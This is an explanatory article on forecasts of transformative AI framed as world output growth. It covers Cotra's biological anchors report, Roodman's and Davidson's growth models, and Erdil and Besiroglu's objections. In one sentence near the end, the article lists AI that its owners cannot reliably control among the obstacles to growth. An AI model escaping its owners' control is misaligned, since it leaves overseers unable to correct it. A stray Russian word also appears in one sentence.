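# Forecasts of transformative AI that are settled by world output growth

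## World output growth as the event being forecast

Some forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions about the economy, for example that world output will grow by 30% in a single year before some date, or double within four years. Researchers, economists, users of forecasting websites and people placing bets have all made numerical forecasts of such events. Statistical agencies already measure output, so these forecasts can be checked without agreement on whether a machine is intelligent. World output has never grown that fast, and the people who think it might mostly think AI would be the cause.

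### Gross world product and its usual growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the final goods and services that the world produces in a year. Final goods and services exclude whatever businesses use up in making something else, so a bakery's flour counts only as part of the bread's value. GWP is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP), which is the same measure for a single country. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, also describes GWP as world population multiplied by average income. The two descriptions agree because the money that buyers spend on output becomes somebody's income. GWP can therefore double if either population or average income doubles while the other stays the same. Improvements in quality count as well as increases in quantity.

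Nominal output is measured at each year's own prices. Real output removes the effect of changing prices. If a country bakes the same million loaves as last year but charges 30% more for each, its nominal output from baking rises by 30% and its real output stays the same. Forecasters in this field use real output because a burst of inflation could settle a question about nominal growth regardless of progress in AI.

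According to Davidson, world output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives an average of 3.7% from 2000 to 2019 and about 3.4% in 2024–25. In October 2026 the IMF put growth at 3.5% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026 (ABC News, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026), and at 3.4% for 2027 (Times of Oman, *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026*, 2026). It also judged that the AI boom was offsetting damage from higher oil and gas prices. Even so, growth remains within its usual range. The World Bank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* gives a lower figure for 2025, 2.7%, largely because the Bank converts national currencies differently.

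### Doubling time

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. If output grows at a constant rate g each year, then after T years it is (1 + g)^T times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2 and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here g is a fraction, so 3% is 0.03, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

| Growth per year | ln(1 + g) | Doubling time |
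|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0296 | about 23 years |
| 18.9% | 0.1731 | 4 years |
| 30% | 0.2624 | about 2.6 years |

The formula assumes a steady rate, which matters when comparing forecasts because a year of 30% growth and a doubling in four years can each happen without the other. An economy that grows by 18.9% a year for four years doubles without ever having a 30% year. One that grows by 30% in a single year and then by 3% in each of the next three ends up only 42% larger.

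### Why forecasters of AI turned to growth

Much of this way of forecasting comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy wanted to know how soon AI might change the world, and by how much, to decide how much to spend on the risks.

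Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky acknowledged that this left a great deal of room for judgment and added a more detailed definition, while calling that one far from precise too. AI systems could meet the второй definition by, for example, performing the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more.

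Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most readers also misunderstood the scale implied by the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because people often spoke of a "fourth industrial revolution" and usually meant something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

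Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, expressed that scale as a growth rate in a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. In the passage that the user nostramus quotes on the forecasting website Metaculus, Cotra estimates that GWP growth rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows at 2–3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would mean 20–30%, enough to more than double the economy within four years. Cotra's definition includes an assumption about how widely people use the software, so it is not quite a prediction about measured output.

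The factor of ten is as much a convention as a measurement. In the historical data used in Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), growth first passed 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, but estimates for early centuries are very uncertain. Other dates or another data series could support a different multiple. Davidson took the upper end of Cotra's range as the threshold to test and called GWP growth above 30% a year "explosive growth".

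Restating transformative AI as a growth rate also let Open Philanthropy use economic evidence to judge whether it is coming. Strong reasons to expect 3% growth until 2100 would also be strong reasons to doubt that transformative AI will arrive this century, whatever computer scientists believed. Davidson wrote the report to find out whether such reasons exist, and concluded that they do not.

The drawback of this approach is that output reflects AI's effects rather than its abilities. Regulation, safety concerns or a few tasks that still need people could hold growth down for years after very capable systems exist. So a forecaster may expect such systems soon and still give 30% growth a low probability.

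### The parts of a growth question

Anyone who writes a growth question has to settle eight matters, and questions that look alike often differ on several of them.

- Whose output: usually the world's, but that of the United States in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the terms of a wager among the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others.
- Total output or output per person: RyanBeck (2022), in *What will world real GDP growth per capita be*, asked Metaculus users about output per person.
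- The threshold: more than 30% in Davidson's definition, at least 15% in the MacAskill–Moll wager.
- The baseline, meaning the level from which growth counts: the previous year, the highest earlier level or an average over several years. The second of these applies in *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a question on the prediction market Manifold.
- The deadline: 1 January 2043 in Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet*, which concerns a wager by the economist Bryan Caplan.
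- A condition, if there is one: only the 15 years after the arrival of human-level AI count in Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020).
- Whether AI must be the cause: Davidson's main probability is for explosive growth that advanced AI drives, while the fast-growth side of the MacAskill–Moll wager wins whatever the cause.
- Who decides: in that wager, the official figures of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, with a neutral arbiter in case of dispute.

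Using total output or output per person makes little difference at a growth threshold of 30%, but the choice matters more at lower thresholds. Since 2000, world output has grown by about 3.4% a year and output per person by about 2.2%, with population growth accounting for the gap.

The choice of baseline can change how a growth forecast is settled. On the World Bank's figures, world output fell by 2.8% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and rose by 6.5% in 2021, which might look like an acceleration. Measured from 2019, the highest earlier year, the rise was 3.5%. This second measure, called peak-relative growth, leaves out recovery from a slump. In an extreme case, if a catastrophe cut world output by a quarter and output fully recovered the following year, growth in the recovery year would be 33%, though the world would be no richer than before the catastrophe.

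Averaging growth over several years keeps a single freak year from settling the forecast, but it can also make a low threshold hard to reach. Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) sets its threshold far below 30%, yet one year of 30% growth and nine ordinary years of 3% would leave the ten-year average just short of 6%. Three years at about 14% and seven ordinary ones would pass it, though none of those three would count as explosive growth.

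### Probabilities, dates, conditions and model runs

Forecasts of growth also differ in the kind of number they contain. The simplest is the probability that an event happens by a deadline. In October 2025, the "community prediction" on Metaculus, an aggregate of its users' forecasts, was a 43% chance that world output would double within some four-year interval before 2050.

A median date is the date by which forecasters give an event a probability of one half. The community's median at the same time was January 2055 for the first year in which real world output exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level. The median doesn't show how widely the probability was spread. A quarter of it fell before December 2035 and another quarter after 2123. The ten-year-average question had a similar median, December 2052, with 20% of the probability beyond 2170, the end of the range of possible answers. Some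 of the forecasters who put probability there presumably thought the event would never happen.

Both of these are unconditional forecasts. They allow for every way the future might go, including futures in which AI research stalls. A conditional forecast assumes that some other event has happened first. Metaculus users put the chance of a year of at least 30% growth at 58%, given that human-level AI arrives and counting only the following 15 years. It would be a mistake to read that as a 58% chance of explosive growth. The two kinds of forecast stand in a fixed relation:

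P(growth) = P(AI) × P(growth, given AI) + P(no AI) × P(growth, given no AI)

Davidson's estimate for this century uses the first half of the formula. He gives a probability above 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to reach 30% by 2100, and a probability above one third that explosive growth follows if it does. Multiplying the two gives an unconditional probability of at least 10%. The second half of the formula adds almost nothing if such growth is very unlikely without AI, as most people in this debate think.

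Two people can agree on a conditional forecast and still disagree widely about how likely explosive growth is. Cotra's draft report gave an 80% probability of human-level AI by 2100, while an earlier report by Davidson, using a different method, gave about 20%. Multiplying each by the 58% from Metaculus gives a chance of explosive growth of about 46% in the first case and 12% in the second, ignoring the 15-year window and differences in what "human-level" means. The disagreement is entirely about whether the AI arrives, which the conditional forecast doesn't show. A conditional forecast also can't be tested if its condition is never met.

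The last kind of number is a model trajectory, the path of output that follows from a set of equations whose assumptions a researcher has chosen and fitted to data. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model to estimates of GWP over some 12,000 years. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. The range covers only the uncertainty inside the model and leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Davidson thinks that chance is large, because models of this type assume that more output leads to more people, whose ideas raise output further, and in rich countries extra output stopped producing extra people around 1880. He therefore takes the model seriously and reports its even odds of explosive growth by 2043, but his own forecast is only "at least 10%" by 2100.

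## The biological anchors report: a growth definition and a forecast of computing cost

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, defines transformative AI by its effect on world growth, but she calculates the year in which a developer could afford enough computing to train such a system. She wrote most of the report before July 2020 and posted it that September as a draft. In the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the estimates were still changing and that the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

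### A definition with an assumption about use

Cotra made Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI quantitative. She defined it as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy". The definition assumes "that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it".

The software must therefore be able to raise world growth to 20–30% a year. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra described the same event as a fall in the economy's doubling time from about 25 years to two and a half, which is equivalent to growth of about 32% a year.

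Because of the condition about use, the forecast can come true without any measured acceleration in growth. Suppose that in 2045 a developer builds software that could do nearly all office and research work, but governments allow it only in a few laboratories, and world growth stays at 3%. If unrestricted use would have raised growth to 25%, then transformative AI arrived in 2045 under Cotra's definition. Growth figures alone also can't show that the forecast failed, because slow growth might mean either that the software was too weak or that people used it too little.

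Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy wanted to name the effect it cared about without arguing over how the software would work internally. She acknowledged that this made the definition less concrete, so for the calculation she pictured one particular route, a single trained model that would bring about the transition if firms ran many copies of it everywhere. Her reference point was a "virtual human" that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply.

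### How much computing a transformative model would need

Developers train a modern AI system by having it attempt a task a vast number of times and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve later attempts. Each attempt takes arithmetic, so the number of operations is a natural measure of a training run's size. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's forecast.

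Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained anything close to one, so she reasoned from the human brain. A report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith gave a central estimate of about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, roughly one for each firing of each synapse. Cotra assumed that the model would need ten times as many, because human designs such as cameras tend to be less efficient than natural counterparts such as eyes, though the model wouldn't have to match a person at everything. She then used the ratio of computing to parameters in existing systems to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

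The size of the training run follows from a formula:

training operations = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Training requires K × P^α data points, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and from experiments on existing models. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. H might be a second for a model that guesses the next word, and it is ten minutes for a model that learns StarCraft only from who wins each ten-minute game.

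As a rough example, with one data point per parameter and a horizon of 30 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × (3 × 10¹⁴), or about 10³² operations, a billion times as many as GPT-3 took. A horizon of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, multiplies the total by a thousand. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

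She dealt with that uncertainty by splitting the brain-sized model into three cases, and added three other biological comparisons. These six estimates are the "anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to the report from a research group that studies AI trends, gives their medians and weights:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
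| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model; 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model; 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model; 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all nervous systems performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
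| None of these | All six estimates are far too low | – | 10% |

The figures for the lifetime and evolution anchors, at the two ends of the range, involve considerable adjustment and simplification. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for about a billion seconds performs only 10²⁴ in total. Cotra raised the median for the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸, partly because somebody would probably have built such a system already if 10²⁴ were enough. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with, on average, the computing power of a nematode worm.

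### When a developer could afford it

Three trends decide when a training run of a given size comes within reach.

- Hardware: the price of computing halves about every two and a half years and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- Algorithms: better methods halve the computing needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- Spending: developers start at about a billion dollars for a single run and double that every two to two and a half years. The ceiling is 1% of the GDP of the largest country, roughly a trillion dollars when spending reaches it around 2050.

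The probability that the run is affordable in year t is then a weighted sum over the anchors:

P(affordable in year t) = Σ wᵢ × P( Cᵢ / Aᵢ(t) ≤ S(t) / c(t) )

Here wᵢ is the weight of anchor i and Cᵢ is the number of operations it requires with 2020 methods. Aᵢ(t) is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced that number, S(t) is the most a developer would spend, and c(t) is the price of one operation. The right-hand side of the inequality is the number of operations the developer could buy with S(t). Cotra used a probability distribution for Cᵢ and a single value for each year for the other quantities.

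A simplified version of the calculation shows why the forecast falls near the middle of the century. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars in 2021. For a developer with a trillion dollars, that cost would need to fall by a factor of a million, or about 20 halvings. If hardware and algorithms each halve it every two and a half years, together they halve it every 15 months, and 20 halvings take 25 years, until 2046. Spending would still be somewhat below a trillion dollars then, so cost and spending would meet a year or two later.

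### The 2020 probabilities and Cotra's own judgment

Epoch AI reports that the full calculation gives probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra told Filan that the median was 2053 and that she rounded it to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled her bottom-line estimates as about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She added that these roughly matched her all-things-considered view in 2020. In 2022, she moved her median to an earlier date.

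Her forecast was close to the model's output but not identical. She told Filan that her distribution was somewhat wider, to allow for the chance that the whole approach was wrong. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, because regulation and other obstacles could delay an affordable system, and too low for the distant future, because researchers would have found other routes by then. This may explain why she gave a probability of 15% for 2036, while the spreadsheet gave about 20% when she tried out different inputs during the interview.

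The same exercise showed roughly how much each input matters. Without algorithmic progress, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 fell from 20% to 12%, and the probability by 2100 fell to 60%. Doubling spending every year raised the 2036 probability to 25%. Starting with spending of 100 billion dollars instead of one billion raised the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%.

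### Objections to the method

Many critics thought that present methods can't learn to reason as people do, however much computing they use, and that progress requires new ideas. Cotra told Filan that she assumes some quantity of computing within the range of the anchors would let researchers work out how to train a transformative model within a few years. Anyone who gives that assumption a probability of 10% should expect at most a 10% chance of transformative AI this century from her model. She put the chance that no anchor is enough at 10% in 2020, falling to 3% by 2100. Karnofsky added that a missing breakthrough delays the date only if researchers fail to find it for decades, despite large amounts of money and talent entering the field.

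Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, criticised the report from the opposite side, rejecting its method and expecting AI sooner, according to the review *Biological Anchors*. He distrusted the anchors and argued that if existing methods would produce transformative AI only in the 2050s, people would find better ones first, making the calculation irrelevant. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered that most of this was aimed at assumptions that Cotra explicitly does not make. She had listed cheaper routes as a reason why transformative AI might come before her date. This answers the charge that she overlooked them, but it also means that her median may be too late. Karnofsky defended the method only modestly. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, and he titled his post on the subject *"Biological anchors"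 is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

The weights are the easiest part to criticise, and Cotra called them the most subjective part of the exercise. Roodman's main criticism of an early draft was its ecumenical approach (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). Cotra replied to this kind of criticism by showing that giving all the anchors equal weight barely moves the median. It does considerably change the probabilities for the next five and ten years, which mattered most to Open Philanthropy's spending. She had also given less weight to any estimate that implied a transformative model would already be cheap, reasoning that somebody would have built it. People who expected such a model within five years complained that this ruled out their view in advance. Cotra accepted that it partly did, but "not in an absolute sense".

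The most damaging error turned out to be in the estimate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra said she had spent the least time on of the model's four main components. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years, because nobody could directly optimise a task as broad as transforming the economy. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later data from Epoch AI, in which algorithms improved about threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold or so she had assumed. Her slower rate explains only part of the gap, because halving every 16 months is only about a 1.7-fold improvement a year.

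Spending and hardware prices came much closer to Cotra's assumptions. However, Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* analysed answers from superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction), who had differed substantially from Cotra on all three trends. The retrospective also cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such trends. A distribution for algorithmic progress would have given early dates more weight.

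### From an affordable training run to fast growth

A better estimate of algorithmic progress changes the date on which a training run becomes affordable, but nothing in the calculation estimates what the trained model would do to the world economy. The calculation's only measure of output is the GDP of the largest country, which Cotra supplies as an input to limit spending. Epoch AI suspects that she would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. Defining it by a fivefold acceleration in growth instead of a tenfold one might well have produced the same median.

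The forecast therefore relies on Cotra's judgment that a model comparable to a remote worker would be enough to produce the growth in the definition. She told Filan that a transformative model released into the world of 2021 would double the economy within a couple of years, and that growth would keep accelerating from there. Several things would have to go right for that to happen.

Someone must first succeed in training the model. Cotra pointed out that developers might have enough money but lack suitable data or practice environments. Training could also take many years if the model had to work through long tasks one after another. She thought developers could avoid this delay under the shorter-horizon anchors by running many attempts in parallel, but she was unsure about the longest horizons and the evolution anchor.

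Fast growth also requires enough hardware to run the model. Suppose that by mid-century better algorithms have cut the medium-horizon requirement a thousandfold, to 3 × 10³¹ operations, and that training takes a year. The training hardware must then perform about 10²⁴ operations a second. If each copy of the model still needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the same hardware could afterwards run about 100 million copies at human speed, a large addition to a world workforce of more than three billion. Under the short-horizon anchor, with the same thousandfold cut, the training hardware could run only about 300,000 copies. Fast growth therefore depends more on other hardware being available when training takes less computation.

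Finally, firms must be free and able to use the model. Cotra's definition assumes that they are, so a forecaster who wants a probability of measured growth has to add this step. The forecaster could combine her even chance by 2050 with an illustrative 80% chance for each of three further steps: developers train the model successfully, firms then use it widely, and wide use raises growth to 20% or more. The probability of fast growth is then 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26%, and each step adds delay. Fast growth could also come earlier than this calculation implies if many specialised systems transformed the economy before anyone could afford a single general one.

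Experience since 2020 gives little evidence about these steps. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the computing available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. World output kept growing at a little over 3% a year. The two facts are compatible, because Cotra expected growth to accelerate only once developers had trained a transformative model, but they show that computing can grow much faster than forecast without a visible change in world growth.

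Cotra told Filan that she treated the economics as a separate "sanity check" on her forecast, and left it to Roodman and Davidson.

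## Probabilities drawn from growth theory and economic history

Davidson based his 2021 report on economic history and growth theory rather than on the trends in computing that Cotra used. He concluded that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible this century, and gave a probability for each.

### Competing readings of the growth record

Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Extending that trend, with a little added for population growth and for poorer countries catching up, gives world growth close to today's rate. Davidson calls this the "standard story". His "explosive growth story" starts from the much longer record of world output. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only about five centuries to rise from 0.3% to 3%, and a simple extension of that pattern reaches 30% within decades. People who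 trust neither extrapolation can adopt his "ignorance story", which holds that growth has risen a great deal for reasons nobody fully understands, so nobody should rule out another rise.

The published projections to 2100 that Davidson found follow the standard story, but they are weaker evidence for it than they appear. They use data from after 1900, and most assume that technology in the leading countries improves at a constant rate. Two statistical projections place explosive growth more than 25 standard deviations from the average, mostly because their models assume a constant long-run growth rate. The models would have kept that assumption even if the data had shown growth speeding up.

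The early figures in the long record are so rough that growth may have been flat from 5000 BCE to 1500 and then risen once, around the Industrial Revolution. Most papers on very long-run growth favour a single break of this kind. Davidson leans towards gradual acceleration, partly because of a study by the economist Michael Kremer of five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago. Their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations at the start, as expected if more people produce more ideas. But five regions are a small sample, and Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

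Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed the report, accepted that growth had accelerated but rejected the inference from one tenfold rise to another. The multiple depends on the starting rate. If early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the multiple is infinite. The increase in percentage points hardly depends on the starting rate, and the only historical example is a rise of about three points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss 3% growth, but he agreed to rely less on the multiple. The multiple is a reason not to dismiss 30% growth out of hand, but it is a poor guide to how likely such growth is.

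### Roodman's extrapolation

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, turned the long acceleration into a forecast. Leaving out random shocks and a minor term, his model is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is steady. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from output since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Growth that speeds up in this way takes output to infinity in a finite time, 1/(B × g) years from now if g is the current growth rate.

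The full model includes shocks, such as a plague or an early invention, that can shift the takeoff by thousands of years. Roodman hoped these shocks would make an explosion possible rather than inevitable, but the model's probability that output never explodes was about 10⁻⁶⁹. Its median date for infinite output was 2047, and explosive growth as Davidson defines it begins about four years earlier.

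Output can't be infinite, and an earlier forecast of this type has failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to world population and predicted, apparently in jest, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved. In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a prediction. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to the model, the simulated boom ended in a collapse.

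The model's date also depends on an overestimate of current growth. The model infers the growth rate from the size of the economy, and its estimate for 2019 was about 7%, more than twice the real figure. The formula above puts infinite output 26 years away if g is 7% and 61 years away if g is 3%. Davidson built a variant that starts from actual recent growth and gives more weight to recent data. Its median for the first year of explosive growth is 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036 and a 15% chance that such growth never occurs. He considers the variant somewhat too cautious, but closer to what the historical data alone would justify. Neither version accounts for the fall in birth rates that broke the link between output and population.

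### Why AI workers could make growth accelerate

That link matters because ideas differ from other inputs. A worker or a machine can be in only one factory at a time, while every factory can use the same solar panel design at once. Doubling the world's workers and machines should therefore double output, and doubling its technology as well should quadruple it. A standard production function expresses this:

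Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α is about 0.3. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because firms can spend output on machines. Labour was also accumulable when extra food meant more surviving children, but it no longer is in rich countries.

Suppose first that labour is not accumulable. Writing g for the growth rate of each quantity, the production function implies

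g_Y = g_A + α × g_K + (1 − α) × g_L

In the long run capital grows in step with output, so g_K equals g_Y and the equation becomes

g_Y = g_L + g_A / (1 − α)

Technology grows more slowly than research effort because ideas get harder to find. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate that 1% growth in research effort sustains about 0.32% growth in technology. If the population and the number of researchers both grow by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.32% and output growth settles at about 1.5%. If both stop growing, so does output. Rich countries have kept incomes growing at 2% a year by increasing the number of researchers much faster than the population, which can't continue indefinitely. Davidson gives this account of modern growth a probability of about 75%, and it is his main reason for expecting growth to slow if advanced AI doesn't arrive.

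Now suppose that AI systems and robots can do any job at lower cost than people. Firms can then buy labour as they buy machines, so capital and labour merge into one accumulable stock, X:

Y = A × X^d

If doubling X doubles output, d is 1. Research effort can now grow as fast as output, because AI systems do the research too. Let r be the 0.32 from above. If growth were steady, X would grow at the same rate as output and technology at r times that rate, so that

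g_Y = r × g_Y + d × g_Y = (r + d) × g_Y

Growth can be steady and positive only if r + d is exactly 1. If the sum is larger, each increase in output leads to a proportionally larger one and growth accelerates, while a smaller sum means growth slows toward zero. With r at 0.32 and d at 1, the sum is 1.32, and it stays above 1 as long as d exceeds 0.68. Growth can therefore accelerate even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

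An example with invented starting values illustrates the pace of growth. AI workers and machines cost four times what they produce in a year. Their owners reinvest a fifth of output and nothing wears out, so the stock grows by 5% a year. Technology improves by 1% a year at first, and research effort grows at the same rate as output. Each doubling of technology makes further progress about nine times as hard, which corresponds to r = 0.32.

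| Years after AI can do all work | Level of technology | Growth of output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 20 | 1.3 | 9% |
| 40 | 2.1 | 15% |
| 50 | 3.1 | 23% |
| 55 | 4.2 | 32% |

If technology stood still, growth would remain at 5%. With research, better technology makes each AI worker and machine more productive, which leaves more output to spend on both. Growth still takes half a century to pass 30%, and Davidson also found that the models he studied could take a few decades to reach that rate. A forecast with a deadline of 2100 must allow for that delay.

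The delay is shorter if AI workers are cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that about $15,000 of hardware could perform as much computation as a human brain. At that price, an economy that saves a fifth of its output could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year without any technological progress. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

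### Davidson's probabilities and their conditions

Davidson published cautious lower bounds alongside less stable central estimates, and some of his figures assume that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

| Event | Condition | Lower bound | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth by 2100 | None | 10%, counting only growth driven by AI | 25–30% |
| Sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time | None | 30% | 45% |
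| Explosive growth | Such AI arrives in time | One third | 60% |
| Explosive growth | No such AI | – | 2% |
| Slowdown, with output doubling only every 50 years or so | None | 25% | 40% |

The 45% is his probability that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job that a top human worker could do remotely. He relied mostly on Cotra's framework, which he used to estimate a 50% probability, while her own best guess was 70%. Two other sources lowered his total slightly. The 2080 date leaves two decades for growth to build up, which he thinks is more than enough.

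He reached the 60% by starting with an 80% chance that AI able to replace workers would tend to produce explosive growth, then allowing a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). He had done very little research on bottlenecks, so the 25% is a rough guess about one of the most disputed steps. If he had chosen the conditional probability directly, he would have said about 75% instead of 60%.

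Davidson put the chance of such AI at 45%, and the chance of explosive growth at 60% with it and 2% without it. Together these give a central estimate of about 28% (0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.02), which he rounded to 30%. The report's summary gives about 25% instead. The 30% also refers to a stricter event than the report's headline definition, because it requires output per person to grow by more than 30% a year for over ten years. Davidson wrote that on another day he might have said anything from 15% to 60%, but he was prepared to defend the lower bound of 10%.

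A doubling every 50 years means growth of about 1.4% a year, less than half the recent rate. In Davidson's central estimates, this slowdown is more likely than explosive growth, though the report is known for its case for fast growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gives explosive growth a 30% probability "conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI systems", but his 30% is unconditional, and his conditional figure is twice as high. A reader who took the 30% as conditional and multiplied it by the 45% chance that the AI arrives would get 14%, about half of Davidson's central estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Davidson's report for its economic argument that AI might set off explosive growth by automating research or by letting capital substitute for labour.

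### Even odds if AI can replace workers

Erdil and Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, examined the case for explosive growth and nine objections to it. They define explosive growth as world output growth above 30%, measured from its previous peak. If AI that can do nearly all human work arrives this century, they judge explosive growth by 2100 "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33–66%. They call any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

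Their introduction, however, gives roughly even unconditional odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen. The two statements are consistent only if such AI is very likely. Even with a conditional probability of 66%, the top of the range, the AI would need to be about 76% likely for the joint probability to reach 50%. The paper argues only for the conditional claim, so that is the figure to compare with Davidson's 60%.

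The authors give five of the nine objections a 10–33% chance of blocking explosive growth: regulation, scarce physical inputs, slow automation, AI that its owners can't reliably control, and faulty statistics. The other four, including physical limits and a preference for human-made services, get 1–10% each. If the objections were independent, taking the middle of each range would leave only about a one-in-four chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. The authors reach even odds because they expect the obstacles to be correlated, since very capable AI would help people overcome most of them, while weak AI would leave many in place. A forecaster who thinks the obstacles are more independent should give explosive growth a lower probability.

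### Regulation, physical inputs and unautomated tasks

On regulation, Jones expected the owners of outdated equipment and the workers whose skills lose value to resist, as they already do at ordinary rates of change. Davidson agreed that this could cause significant delay, but thought that if one region allowed full automation, it would outgrow the others until they copied it or it came to dominate world output. Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument from history. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took both abroad. Erdil and Besiroglu expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has a real but incomplete effect, more than the regulation of nuclear power. The English case concerns one country trying to keep a technology to itself, so it is weaker evidence about governments that restrict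 AI at home.

Energy and land leave room for much more output. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could rise a hundredfold even if each unit needed as much energy and land as today. At 30% a year, that rise would take less than 18 years, so these limits would stop explosive growth only after it had begun. How fast firms can build is a tighter constraint. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years, which is half the 30% threshold. Jones added that some research has to wait for slow experiments, such as those that need a new particle collider.

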